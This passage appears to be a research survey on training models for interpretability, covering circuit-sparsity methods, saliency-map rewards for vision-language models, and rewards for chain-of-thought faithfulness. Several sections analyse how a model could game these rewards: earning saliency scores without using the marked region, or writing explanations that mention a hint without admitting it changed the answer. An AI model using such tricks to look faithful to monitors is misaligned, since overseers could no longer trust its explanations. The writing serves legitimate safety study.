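The sum runs over all connections, $w_{jk}$ is a connection's weight, and $d_{jk}$ is its length. A similar term penalizes the neurons' biases. In one set of experiments, a connection straight up to the next layer adds 0.1 to the penalty per unit of weight, and one that crosses the whole width adds about 2.1. Gradient descent therefore shrinks long connections first.

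Gradient descent can also get stuck. Suppose a neuron at the left edge of one layer connects to the far right of the next, and a neuron at the right edge connects to the far left, both with weight 1. The penalty for these two connections is 4.2. If the neurons were swapped, along with all their connections, the penalty would fall to 0.2 and the network would compute the same function. Gradient descent could make this swap only by weakening the connections in one place and rebuilding them in another, which would probably raise the task loss along the way.

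Liu and colleagues therefore make such swaps directly. Every 200 training steps, they pick the $k$ neurons in each layer with the largest total weight, try swapping each with every other neuron in its layer, and make the swap that lowers the penalty most. With $n$ neurons per layer and $L$ layers, the computation grows in proportion to $nkL$. Trying every order of the neurons would take far too long.

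A swap leaves $Q$ unchanged, because $Q$ depends on which neurons are connected and not on where they sit. The swap helps later, by changing which connections are long and therefore which ones the penalty shrinks next. Liu and colleagues compared the parts of their method on one small regression problem. A plain penalty on weights gave a sparse network without clear modules. Using distances or swaps alone gave fairly readable networks, and combining them looked best by eye. But when they deleted small weights to see how few the network needed, distances without swaps did as well as the full method.

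Problems with a known structure provide better evidence. In one, the first output depended only on inputs 2 and 4 and the second only on inputs 1 and 3. The trained network split into two parts with the right inputs in each. Another network, trained to add numbers modulo 59, formed three modules. Removing any one cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but the modules seem to depend on each other more than that implies, since a majority vote among three should still work with one voter missing.

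The method lowered accuracy on the MNIST digits from 98.5% to 98.0%. On one of the formulas, the error rose about elevenfold but stayed small. All experiments ran on a laptop processor in at most two hours. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the method works on large language models.

### Searching architectures for "introspectability"

Search can also change a network's design and leave the weights to gradient descent. Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*, looked for image classifiers that were both accurate and "introspectable", by which they mean that images of different classes produce clearly different activations. (NAS stands for neural architecture search.) For each of $C$ classes, they average the activations of all layers over that class's images to get a vector $a_c$. The score is the average cosine distance between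 these vectors:

$$\frac{2}{C(C-1)}\sum_{c<k}\left(1-\frac{a_c\cdot a_k}{|a_c|\,|a_k|}\right)$$

Two classes with the same pattern of activity contribute 0, and two classes that activate entirely different units contribute 1.

Each network repeats a small building block with six slots, each holding one of five operations, so there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ designs. The search uses NSGA-II, the algorithm that Clune and colleagues adapted. It starts by training 64 random designs and measuring their accuracy and introspectability on held-out images, then mixes and mutates the designs with the best trade-offs to get the next 64. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The best values in a row can come from different networks.

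| Search on CIFAR-10 | Best accuracy | Median accuracy | Best introspectability | Median introspectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 87.7% | 84.3% | 0.328 | 0.077 |
| Both scores | 87.9% | 74.6% | 0.552 | 0.196 |
| Both scores, with introspectability also in the loss | 87.7% | 74.2% | 0.654 | 0.249 |

The search kept accurate designs and found more introspectable ones, but few designs were both. Accurate networks used more convolutions, which detect local patterns, while introspectable ones used more pooling, which averages neighboring values. Some highly introspectable networks were no more accurate than guessing.

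The CIFAR-10 search took six days on one GPU, or about four minutes per network over 34 generations of 64 networks. The last row of the table was possible because introspectability has a gradient. Carmichael and colleagues mostly avoided using the gradient because it slowed training by several orders of magnitude, so they used search to save computation.

They also tested whether the score is useful. They gave 20% of the images wrong labels and looked for images whose activations lay far from their class average. They found more of the wrong labels with the more introspectable network. This is a practical benefit, but the test uses the same distances as the score, so it gives little evidence of whether a person can follow how the network reaches a decision.

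Carmichael and colleagues point out that someone with access to the model could game the score by adding blocks that the output ignores. Suppose two classes have identical average activations, a vector of length 1. An extra block that outputs 10 in one unit for the first class and 10 in another for the second would change the cosine distance from 0 to $1 - 1/101 \approx 0.99$. The search could not find this trick because its five operations cannot build such a block. A small search space limits the ways a search can game the score, along with what else it can find.

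### People's speed as the score

Lage and colleagues used people's response times to choose among decision trees, whereas none of the scores above involves a human reader. Participants saw a tree and an example, such as the features of one mushroom, and worked out the tree's answer. A tree's score is a fixed maximum time minus their average response time.

To limit the work for people, the 500 trees for each dataset first had to pass an accuracy threshold, 95% for mushrooms and 80% for the census data, and participants saw only eight examples for each tree they tested. The statistical model that chose the next tree was a Gaussian process, which predicts the response time $\mu$ for each untested tree and the uncertainty $\sigma$ of that prediction. It bases the prediction on tested trees that rely on similar inputs. The next tree is the one with the lowest

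$$\mu - \kappa\sigma, \qquad \kappa = 1$$

Suppose a model predicts 20 seconds for one tree with an uncertainty of 2, and 24 seconds for another with an uncertainty of 8. Subtracting the uncertainty from each prediction gives 18 and 16, so people test the second tree. It is probably slower, but it has a better chance of being much faster.

For the mushroom data, nine people answered eight questions each in each of ten rounds, for a total of 720 answers. Testing all 500 trees this way would have required 36,000. Response times fell over the rounds on both datasets, but with so few people the differences were not statistically significant. The participants also took the quizzes in order, so practice could have made them faster. When one person took the same quiz ten times, their time improved by only about two seconds, less than the drop in the main experiment, but this check involved only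 that person.

Response times in the failed pilot on Mechanical Turk were noisy. Two trees with different path lengths had average times of 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, each with a standard error of two to three seconds. A full run with samples that size would have cost about $1,000. Lage and colleagues also designed a version for neural networks, in which people see a small tree fitted to the network's behavior around one example. They tested that version only in simulations, with formulas in place of people.

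### Tuning a few weights outside the network

Gaussian processes work best when there are few numbers to choose. In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used one to tune a language model's reward rather than the model itself. A separate reward model gives each finished answer a single score. Attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME can estimate how much each token contributed to that score, so a trainer can divide the reward among the tokens by contribution. Koo and colleagues searched for the best weights on SHAP, LIME, the reward model's attention and the original undivided reward. The weights sum to 1, so the search has at most three free numbers.

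Each trial set the weights, trained the language model with PPO on 80 examples, and measured the average reward on validation prompts. The first five of the 25 trials used weights spread across the range, and the Gaussian process chose the weights for the other 20.

| Reward on the HH-RLHF helpfulness data | Average test reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 5.94 | 48.7% |
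| SHAP, weights set by hand | 5.91 | 54.0% |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 56.3% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, tuned | 5.74 | 51.0% |

The last search could have matched the one above it by giving attention a weight of zero. It did worse, so either the search failed or training noise was larger than the gains. Koo and colleagues acknowledge that 25 trials may be too few. Each trial also continues from the best model so far, so the same weights could get a different result later in the search.

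The attributions explain the reward model, and they only help the language model learn which tokens contributed to its reward, so the training does not target interpretability. Koo and colleagues argue that dividing the reward this way leaves the best possible policy unchanged.

They also compare training curves step by step, which leaves out the time spent on attributions. Their SHAP-type method needs up to 40,000 reward-model runs for a 200-token answer, and this number grows with the square of the answer's length. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested four other ways of giving rewards within an answer, and none beat plain GRPO with the same training time. One of them was ahead per update but finished 7.8 percentage points behind when training time was equal.

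### Small circuits from a hard limit on weights

The best evidence for readable structure in language models comes from a method that needs no search over variants. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models with AdamW, a common form of gradient descent. After each step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated computations.

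To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and similar units) that still performs well when every other node is fixed at its average activation. They used a straight-through gradient to train masks that keep or remove each node, lowering both the task loss and the number of nodes. They then counted the connections left. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

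Training never used the circuit size, just as it never used $Q$ in the evolution experiments, so a smaller circuit is not a sign of gaming. Gao and colleagues still call circuit size only a proxy, and they spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits trying to understand them. One circuit counts brackets by averaging over the preceding text. If so, a long list should dilute the count and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two, and the full model made that mistake. A correct prediction about new inputs is much stronger evidence than a small circuit, though Gao and colleagues chose these three circuits because they seemed simple.

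*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to reach frontier models. Training on more text also generally made the circuits larger, even as predictions improved, which is a reason to consider rewarding small circuits directly.

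### The cost of rewarding circuits directly

There seems to be no published attempt from 2025 or 2026 to train a language model with a reward for a property of its own circuits. The closest work rewards something else. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) is about circuits inside reward models. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to find circuits in a model that stays fixed. The agent removes connections one at a time, and its reward is the change in

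$$\Phi = w\Big(1-\frac{k}{K}\Big) - \lambda\max(0,\ \tau - f)$$

where $k$ of $K$ candidate connections remain, $f$ measures how faithfully they reproduce the model's behavior, and $\tau$ is the required faithfulness. A trainer could use the final value of $\Phi$ to score the language model itself, but would have to find a new circuit for every variant.

We can roughly estimate the compute needed to search for circuits in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides into 476 components for this purpose. Suppose there are 20 tasks, each with 100 prompts of 100 tokens. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so one pass over a task's prompts takes $2 \times 1.7\times10^9 \times 10^4 = 3.4\times10^{13}$ operations, or 0.17 seconds on a GPU performing $2\times10^{14}$ operations per second. The simplest circuit search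 removes each component in turn and puts it back if the model gets worse, which takes 476 passes per task. Evolution strategies would repeat the search for about 30 copies of the model per update.

| Circuit search | One copy, 20 tasks | One update, 30 copies | 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No circuit, task performance only | 3.4 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 8.5 GPU-hours |
| Remove 476 components in turn | 27 minutes | 13.5 hours | 4,000 GPU-hours |
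| Train masks for 1,000 steps | 2.8 hours | 85 hours | 25,500 GPU-hours |

The last row assumes that each step of mask training takes as long as three passes, and 1,000 steps is a guess. A large laboratory could carry out any of these runs. But the middle row treats a whole attention head as one component, so its circuits would be much harder to read than those of Gao and colleagues. If people had to spend a day reading each circuit, a single update would take 30 researcher-days for one task.

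Estimating each component's importance with a quick attribution would avoid most of the passes. However, *reward-lens* (2026) found on two reward models that linear attribution did not predict which components mattered when researchers intervened on them. It would be safer to find the circuit once per update and test all 30 copies with it, which would cut an update from 13.5 hours to about half an hour. But once the circuit is fixed, its task loss has an ordinary gradient, so the trainer could use gradient descent to make the circuit work by itself and search only when choosing a new one.

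The reward would also be easy to game. A model could learn small separate circuits for the 20 tasks and keep tangled circuits for everything else, so a fair test would need tasks not used in training. It would also need a second way of finding circuits, because *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* found several different circuits for the same subject that preserved the model's accuracy about equally well. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) raises the same concern in a study of weight-sparse models trained with GRPO.

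## Saliency maps as rewards for vision and reasoning models

Finding a circuit takes hundreds of runs of a model, but a saliency map can come from numbers the model already computes. This makes maps practical for GRPO, which has to score every rollout. Vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, often rely more on the wording of a question than on the picture, so Gong and colleagues used a saliency map as the reward in Saliency-R1.

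### From attention to a reward

A vision-language model divides a picture into patches and processes them as tokens alongside the text. In each layer, several *attention heads* let a token draw on earlier tokens. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, then computes a weighted sum of their *value vectors*, which carry the tokens' content. Models trained with Saliency-R1 write out their reasoning before they answer, so the saliency map traces the path from the picture through the reasoning to the answer.

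For one head, let $a_{rp}$ be the weight that reasoning token $r$ gives to patch $p$, and let $b_r$ be the weight that the answer token gives to reasoning token $r$. Multiplying the two and summing over the reasoning tokens gives a composed weight from the patch to the answer. The method then projects the patch's value vector toward the output, to find how much one unit of attention to the patch would raise the answer token's logit, the number that determines its probability. Calling this effect $v_p$, the patch's contribution is

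$$c_p = \sum_{\text{layers, heads}} v_p \sum_r b_r\, a_{rp}$$

Gong and colleagues add up the contributions for all answer tokens and set negative totals to zero. The reward is the share of what remains that falls inside the marked box:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{box}} \max(0, c_p)}{\sum_{p} \max(0, c_p)}$$

In a simple example, a model has one head and a picture has three patches, only the first of which is in the box. The answer gives two reasoning tokens weights of 0.5 and 0.2. The first reasoning token gives the patches weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second gives them weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1.

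| Patch | Composed weight | $v_p$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in the box) | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.22 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.11 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.07 | −1 | −0.07, counted as 0 |

The reward is 0.44/0.55 = 0.80. If the answer in another rollout gave 0.2 to the first reasoning token and 0.5 to the second, the reward would be 0.60.

The model also gets up to 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for the right format, so two correct rollouts would earn 2.80 and 2.60. Without the saliency reward, they would tie. The saliency reward never exceeds 1, so a wrong answer can at best tie with a correct one in the same format.

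Because GRPO uses only the value of the ratio, the attention itself changes only as a side effect.

The map leaves out the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and most of the indirect routes through other tokens. The composed weight also multiplies two attention weights from the same layer. Information that a reasoning token receives from the picture in one layer can reach the answer only through later layers, so the formula describes a route that it cannot take. Gong and colleagues call this step a heuristic and accept that slower methods may give more faithful maps.

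### Accuracy and grounding

The models were Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Training began with ordinary fine-tuning on 272,881 examples of written reasoning, followed by GRPO on 8,080 questions about photographs, documents and charts. Each question came with a box, and GRPO used eight rollouts per question. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with averages calculated from the published scores on nine benchmarks. One of the nine, SalBench, tests whether the model can spot the odd one out among similar objects.

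| Training | Average of nine benchmarks | SalBench | Share of map in box | Map's peak in box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 49.1 | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 66.0 | 57.1 | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO without the saliency reward | 67.1 | 56.5 | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with it | 68.6 | 63.7 | 30.1% | 38.6% |

The saliency reward added 1.5 points, and more than half of that came from SalBench. The share of the saliency map inside the box is the reward itself, so its rise on held-out questions shows only that the optimization worked.

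A model trained on the saliency reward alone averaged 68.0, which beats GRPO with rewards for correct answers and format. This surprising result suggests that the score tracks something useful. How the maps are combined also matters. When Gong and colleagues summed the maps of the reasoning tokens without linking them to the answer, the average fell to 66.6, below the model with no saliency reward.

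### A comparison from equal starting weights

In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) retrained Saliency-R1 on Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, and tested it on 25 benchmarks. They kept the released saliency-map code almost unchanged and started every trained method from the same fine-tuned weights. They also allowed longer texts and added a reward for exactly matching the reference answer, which their own models also received.

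| Model | Average of 25 benchmarks | SalBench | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.1 | 43.3 | 63.2 |
| Fine-tuned starting point | 62.7 | 60.7 | 59.7 |
| GRPO without a saliency reward | 63.5 | 59.8 | 57.1 |
| Saliency-R1 | 63.6 | 62.7 | 58.3 |
| EASE | 62.9 | 58.6 | 62.6 |
| Self-Saliency | 64.3 | 64.7 | 55.7 |

In the rerun, the saliency reward in Saliency-R1 added only 0.1 points on average. The wider choice of benchmarks explains part of the difference from the original result. On the eight percentage-scored benchmarks that both papers used, the gain was 1.5 points in the original and 0.5 in the rerun. The reward still helped on SalBench.

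Berger and colleagues object that Saliency-R1 sets where the model should look before the model has reasoned about the question. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, the question is what device is to the left of the instrument that has a girl to its right. To find the device, the model must first look at the girl and the instrument. If the box covered only the device, the reward would count attention to the other two as a mistake.

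Their own method, Self-Saliency, takes its regions from the model's reasoning. A classifier picks out the sentences that describe the picture, and Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a description, draws boxes around the objects those sentences mention. The score for a sentence is the average attention inside the boxes divided by the highest attention anywhere in the picture. The method uses only two attention heads, chosen because their scores correlated best with correct answers.

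To test whether the source of the boxes matters, Berger and colleagues trained one version with boxes based on the question and another with a fixed rectangle in the center of every picture. These versions averaged 63.3 and 63.4, no better than training without a saliency reward. This is a useful control because random maps had helped about as much as human ones in earlier work on visual questions. But the advantage of Self-Saliency is fragile, since dividing by the average attention instead of the maximum lowered its result to 63.2. Berger and colleagues also tuned the weight of their own reward but left Saliency-R1's at 1. Their error bars cover the choice of test questions but not the variation between training runs.

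They then checked how the model had raised its score. Its reasoning shrank from 230 to 150 tokens and referred to larger regions. On the same text, the two rewarded heads put 46.2% of their visual attention on the relevant regions both before and after training. Across all heads in that layer, the share rose from 61.2% to 62.1%. The model had mostly learned to write about what it already attended to. This is expected with GRPO, since its gradient has no activation term.

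Whether this counts as gaming depends on the goal. Reasoning that matches the model's attention may describe it more accurately, even if the model does not see any better. But the model could also achieve this match by leaving out small details that are hard to locate. Its results on high-resolution pictures improved, which is some evidence that it did not. On HallusionBench, which tests for answers that the picture contradicts, it did worse than every other model in the table.

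In *Attend to Evidence*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train attention directly with a differentiable loss. Their method, EASE, turns each box into a smooth target and pulls the attention in one middle layer toward it, but only on rollouts with correct answers. They report gains of 2.5 to 3.1 points over DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on three models. Berger and colleagues found a similar gain over DAPO on photographs, but their DAPO-trained model scored slightly below the model they started from. They also ran EASE in different software from the other methods, so we can't tell from their table whether a direct gradient works better than a reward.

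### AtManRL: rewarding reasoning that affects the answer

A language model may reach an answer without using the reasoning it writes. Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *AtManRL* by rewarding reasoning that influences the answer. For each finished rollout, they suppress attention to the reasoning and measure how much of that attention must be restored for the model to produce the answer.

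They do this with a mask, a table of numbers added to the model's attention scores before the model turns them into weights. Every entry for the reasoning starts at −0.4, which the software multiplies by ten. This cuts a reasoning token's weight, relative to tokens outside the reasoning, to $e^{-4}$ (about 2%) of its original value. The model stays frozen while 200 steps of gradient descent adjust the mask to restore the probability of the answer. Entries should rise toward zero for the tokens that the answer depends on and stay low for the rest.

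The paper's subtitle mentions "Differentiable Attention Saliency", but gradient descent on the saliency measure trains only the mask, and no gradient passes from the mask to the model's parameters. The trainer averages the finished mask into a single number, which GRPO adds to a reward of 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

The printed formula for the reward appears to have the wrong sign. It divides each entry by −0.4, so an entry that has not moved counts as 1 and a fully restored one counts as 0. If one of three entries recovers to −0.2, the score is (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.83. If all three recover to −0.2, the score is 0.5. This would reward reasoning that the answer doesn't need, whereas Höth and colleagues describe the score as measuring how strongly the reasoning must be switched back on. Their software may differ from the formula, but anyone who reimplements the method should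 check the sign.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B on school math problems and on MMLU. The reasoning was 44% shorter on the math problems and 46% shorter on MMLU than with training on correct answers alone. The chance that at least one of four attempts was correct hardly changed (90.0% to 89.6% on the math problems, and 78.5% to 78.6% on MMLU). On the math problems, numbers and symbols made up more of the text, and common words made up less.

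Shorter reasoning with the same success rate is useful, but a simple length penalty might have produced it too, and Höth and colleagues did not compare against one. They also did not test whether the reasoning had become more faithful. By their own account, influence on the answer is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could work out the answer internally, write "so the result is 42" and copy the 42. Suppressing that token would change the answer, but the text would not explain where the number came from. Averaging over all tokens favors this behavior, because any step that doesn't directly affect the final answer lowers the score. Höth and colleagues also worry that the reward discourages the model from going back to correct a mistake.

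### Whether attention measures use

A model can attend to the right place and still get the answer wrong. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the larger of the models that Gong and colleagues trained. When shown a version of the Audi logo with five circles, the model attended strongly to all five but answered "4". *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found the same problem in several models. It also found that highlighting the regions their deeper layers attended to made their answers more accurate, which suggests that those regions contained useful evidence the models had not fully used.

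*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined LLaVA-1.5 on questions about whether an object is present. The model's attention was focused on exactly the right object in about 15% of its failures and scattered in about 22% of its correct answers, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day is rainy. Because these two patterns offset each other, how focused the attention was had almost no correlation with correctness.

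More attention to the picture is not good evidence of better vision either. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* that ordinary reinforcement learning consistently raises attention from reasoning tokens to image tokens in the middle and late layers. They measured vision by counting the questions a model answers correctly with the picture but incorrectly with a black image in its place. This number did not rise consistently over training.

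Deletion and insertion tests check a saliency map by removing or restoring pixels and measuring the effect on the model's output. Gong and colleagues removed the most salient pixels and measured how likely the model's original output remained, on a scale where the full picture gives 100 and a blank one gives 0. On photo captions, removing 5% of the pixels lowered the score to 71, compared with 76 for the next-best method and 84 for raw attention. Restoring 15% of the pixels to a blank picture raised the score to 14, while a slower method reached 24. The map therefore does better than raw attention at finding pixels that matter. But they ran these tests on the 3-billion-parameter model before training, and a map can become less faithful once a model trains against it.

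A noise test on the trained model is more relevant. Gong and colleagues blurred either the marked region or the background with random noise and measured accuracy. The column headings in their table seem to be mixed up, since accuracy would otherwise rise with more noise. With the likely correction, the results are:

| Accuracy lost | Original model | Saliency-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker noise in the marked region | 10.0 points | 16.4 points |
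| Stronger noise in the marked region | 20.3 points | 25.5 points |
| Weaker noise in the background | 6.9 points | 8.0 points |
| Stronger noise in the background | 15.4 points | 15.4 points |

The trained model depends more on the marked region, which is the best evidence that Saliency-R1 changed what the model uses. The results do not support the claim that background noise hurts it less. The comparison leaves out the model trained without the saliency reward, so fine-tuning or the reward for correct answers could have caused the change. In a separate study, 12 volunteers rated the trained model's maps 4.5 out of 5 and the original's 3.6, but people cannot tell from a map whether the model used the region.

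A model could earn Saliency-R1's reward without using the region in several ways:

- **A tiny contribution.** The reward is a ratio, so dividing every contribution in the worked example by 100 still gives 0.80. The answer could come almost entirely from the question's wording. Hu and colleagues' loss has the same gap, because it also looks only at how attention is distributed within the picture.
- **Contributions that cancel.** If one patch in the box raises the answer's logit by 1 and another lowers it by 1, their combined effect is zero. The map drops the negative one and counts the other in full.
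- **Raising every answer equally.** A patch that adds the same amount to the logits of "red" and "blue" does not help the model choose between them, but the map counts it as evidence for whichever one the model gives.
- **Overruling in later layers.** The model can read the region correctly and then replace what it read with a memorized answer, as it may have done with the Audi logo.

Nobody has shown that Saliency-R1's models do any of these things, and GRPO can reinforce a trick only if some rollouts already contain it. Researchers could check directly by editing the marked region so that the correct answer changes, then seeing whether the model's answer changes with it.

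Attention also has biases unrelated to the question. Berger and colleagues found that four models gave patches at the picture's border 1.2 to 1.5 times their proportional share of attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the top left corner got 6.6 times its share, but the regions people mark as relevant are mostly near the center. Weighting attention by value vectors, as Saliency-R1 does, should help if those corner patches carry little content. Self-Saliency uses raw attention, and its training mainly moved attention from the corners to other parts of the border.

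### The cost per rollout

Saliency-R1's map needs only attention weights and value vectors that the model has already computed. Gong and colleagues measured the time per map, including running the model, at 2.6 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for the fastest alternative and 5.6 seconds for the slowest.

Memory is the bigger problem. If a model with 36 layers of 32 heads writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning about an image of 256 patches, there are 36 × 32 × 256 × 1,000, or about 295 million, attention weights from the reasoning to the image. At two bytes each, they take up 0.6 GB per rollout and 4.7 GB for a group of eight. Storing the weights between all pairs of tokens in a 1,500-token sequence would take 5.2 GB per rollout.

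To avoid storing attention weights during sampling, Berger and colleagues generated the text first, then ran the finished sequence through the model once more to recover the same weights. This adds one pass per rollout. Training Self-Saliency took 46 hours on eight H100 GPUs, one of which ran only Grounding DINO.

AtManRL needs far more compute because it trains a new mask for every rollout. If a backward pass takes as long as a forward pass, 200 steps of mask training take as long as 400 forward passes. Generating a rollout and training on it takes about as much arithmetic as four forward passes, although generation takes longer than this suggests because it produces one token at a time. Höth and colleagues used 48 A100 GPUs for a model with 3 billion parameters.

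| Method | What it scores | Where it uses a gradient of the score | Added work per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-R1 | Share of the map inside a marked box | Nowhere | Stored attention weights, or one more pass |
| Self-Saliency | Attention to objects that the reasoning mentions | Nowhere | Attention from two heads, a sentence classifier and an object finder |
| AtManRL | How much attention to the reasoning the answer needs | In the mask, with the model frozen | 200 forward and backward passes |
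| EASE | Match between attention and a marked box | In the model itself | Attention in one layer, for at most 64 tokens |

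## Rewarding explanations that name what changed the answer

A saliency map does not show whether the model used what it attended to. Cheah and colleagues instead base their reward on the model's behavior. An explanation should name a change to the prompt if and only if that change altered the answer. Other groups use similar tests, mostly to fine-tune models on corrected explanations.

### The reward and the correlation

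Cheah and colleagues insert either a word or a hint into each multiple-choice question. The word is a random adjective or adverb, such as "secretly". The hint always favors a wrong answer, for example by stating that the user's teacher believes the answer is A. *Influence*, $I$, is 1 if the insertion changes the model's decision and 0 if it does not. *Mention*, $M$, is 1 if the explanation contains the inserted word or refers to the person behind the hint, and 0 otherwise. The reward is 1 when $M = I$ and 0 otherwise.

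*Phi-CCT* is the correlation between influence and mention over a whole dataset, where CCT stands for correlational counterfactual test. Suppose the insertion is influential in exactly half of the examples. Let $a$ be the share of influential insertions that the model mentions, $b$ the share of non-influential ones that it mentions, and $m = (a+b)/2$ the overall share. Then

$$\text{average reward} = \frac{1+a-b}{2}, \qquad \text{Phi-CCT} = \frac{a-b}{2\sqrt{m(1-m)}}$$

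A model that mentions 80% of influential insertions and 20% of the others has an average reward of 0.8 and a Phi-CCT of 0.6. A model that always mentions the insertion ($a = b = 1$) or never does ($a = b = 0$) has an average reward of 0.5. The correlation is undefined in both of these cases, and Cheah and colleagues count it as zero.

This is why they balanced the data. If only a fifth of insertions were influential, a model could earn 0.8 by never mentioning anything.

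### Training with GRPO

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each model needed its own dataset, because a word that changes one model's answer may not change the other's. They used 6,000 training examples from two sources, one about whether a sentence follows from another and one about everyday social situations.

For each prompt, the trainer appends the model's decision and samples 16 explanations of it. Only the explanation contributes to the GRPO loss, so the reward does not directly train the decision. All 16 explanations share one label for whether the insertion influenced the decision. If it did and four explanations mention it, those four get an advantage of 1.73 each and the other twelve get −0.58 each. If the insertion had no influence, the signs reverse.

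The model never sees the answer it would have given without the insertion, so it has to learn to predict that answer. Training took about 60 hours per model on one consumer graphics card.

### Results, and some errors in reporting them

The table gives Phi-CCT before and after training. The new datasets are ComVE and StrategyQA, which test common sense and multi-step reasoning.

| Model and insertion | Held-out examples, before | After | New datasets, before | After |
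|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama3.1-8B, hints | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B, hints | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The gains on held-out examples are large, but a Phi-CCT of 0.664 means that mention and influence agree in at most 83% of cases. On new datasets, only Qwen3-8B with hints kept its full gain, although Cheah and colleagues describe the generalization as consistent. With random words, both models ended up close to zero.

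The paper also includes a supervised experiment, in which a model answers yes or no to whether the insertion changed its decision. The text gives the same scores on hints for both experiments, 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen, but the full results show that these figures come from reinforcement learning. The supervised Qwen model scored 0.592 on held-out hints and only 0.132 on the new datasets, not the 0.691 the text implies. The supervised Llama results look mislabeled, since the model trained on hints scores 0.271 on hints and 0.667 on random words.

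A similar mix-up affects their most interesting claim. They report that Llama, trained only on random words, scored 0.178 on hints, and suggest that it had learned an abstract rule about disclosing influences. In the full results, 0.178 is the score of the model trained on hints and tested on random words. Training on random words barely raised the score on hints, from 0.038 to 0.057. So there is some transfer, but it no longer fits their explanation that random words are the harder training signal. Qwen showed no gain on random words after training on hints.

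I suspect that hints were easier partly because they always favor a wrong answer. A model that agrees with a wrong hint was probably swayed by it, so mentioning the hint whenever the answer matches it is a good rule that requires no self-knowledge. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on trivia questions and common misconceptions. With wrong suggestions, the rule's accuracy was 94% to 99%, averaged over cases where the suggestion influenced the answer and cases where it didn't. No such rule is available for random words, which may be why the gains with them nearly disappeared on new datasets. Cheah and colleagues did not compare their models with this rule.

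### What counts as a mention

Cheah and colleagues checked explanation length and copying for signs of gaming. Explanations became shorter, particularly when they left out the insertion, but copying did not rise noticeably when the model correctly mentioned an influential insertion.

Shorter explanations are a drawback if a person needs the context. The two checks can also be passed by an explanation that mentions what changed the answer without saying that it did so. In one example, a colleague's hint changes Qwen's answer to a question about a bicyclist. The trained model justifies the new answer from the description of the bicyclist, then adds that the colleague's answer is correct. This earns the full reward, although a reader would take it to mean that the model agreed with the colleague independently. With random words, restating the question can count as a mention.

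In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) set a stricter test. They add a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and have a second model read the first model's reasoning and predict what the answer would have been without the cue. A passing reference to the professor is less likely to be enough, because the second model has to work out whether the opinion affected the answer. After training on a logic dataset, a monitor caught 87% of the cases where a cue had changed the answer, up from 12%, and raised false alarms in under 3% of the others.

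### Labels that go out of date

Cheah and colleagues computed the influence labels once, from the starting model. As training changes the model, an insertion that used to change its decision may stop doing so. The reward then trains the model to describe how the starting model made decisions.

They warn that their scores may have risen partly because the model's decisions drifted toward the old labels. Suppose 100 hints are labeled "influential", but the model follows only 60 of them when sampled. If its explanations mention all 100, they are right 60 times. If the model then starts to follow every hint, the same explanations are right all 100 times, and the score improves because the model has become easier to sway.

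Decisions can drift toward the labels only if the two disagree to begin with. Cheah and colleagues made the labels with deterministic decoding, so the starting model reproduces them exactly when decoded the same way. Any later drift toward the labels could only undo earlier drift away from them. Decisions could still change in a way that makes a hint's influence easier to predict. For example, the model might start following every hint from a teacher and none from a friend.

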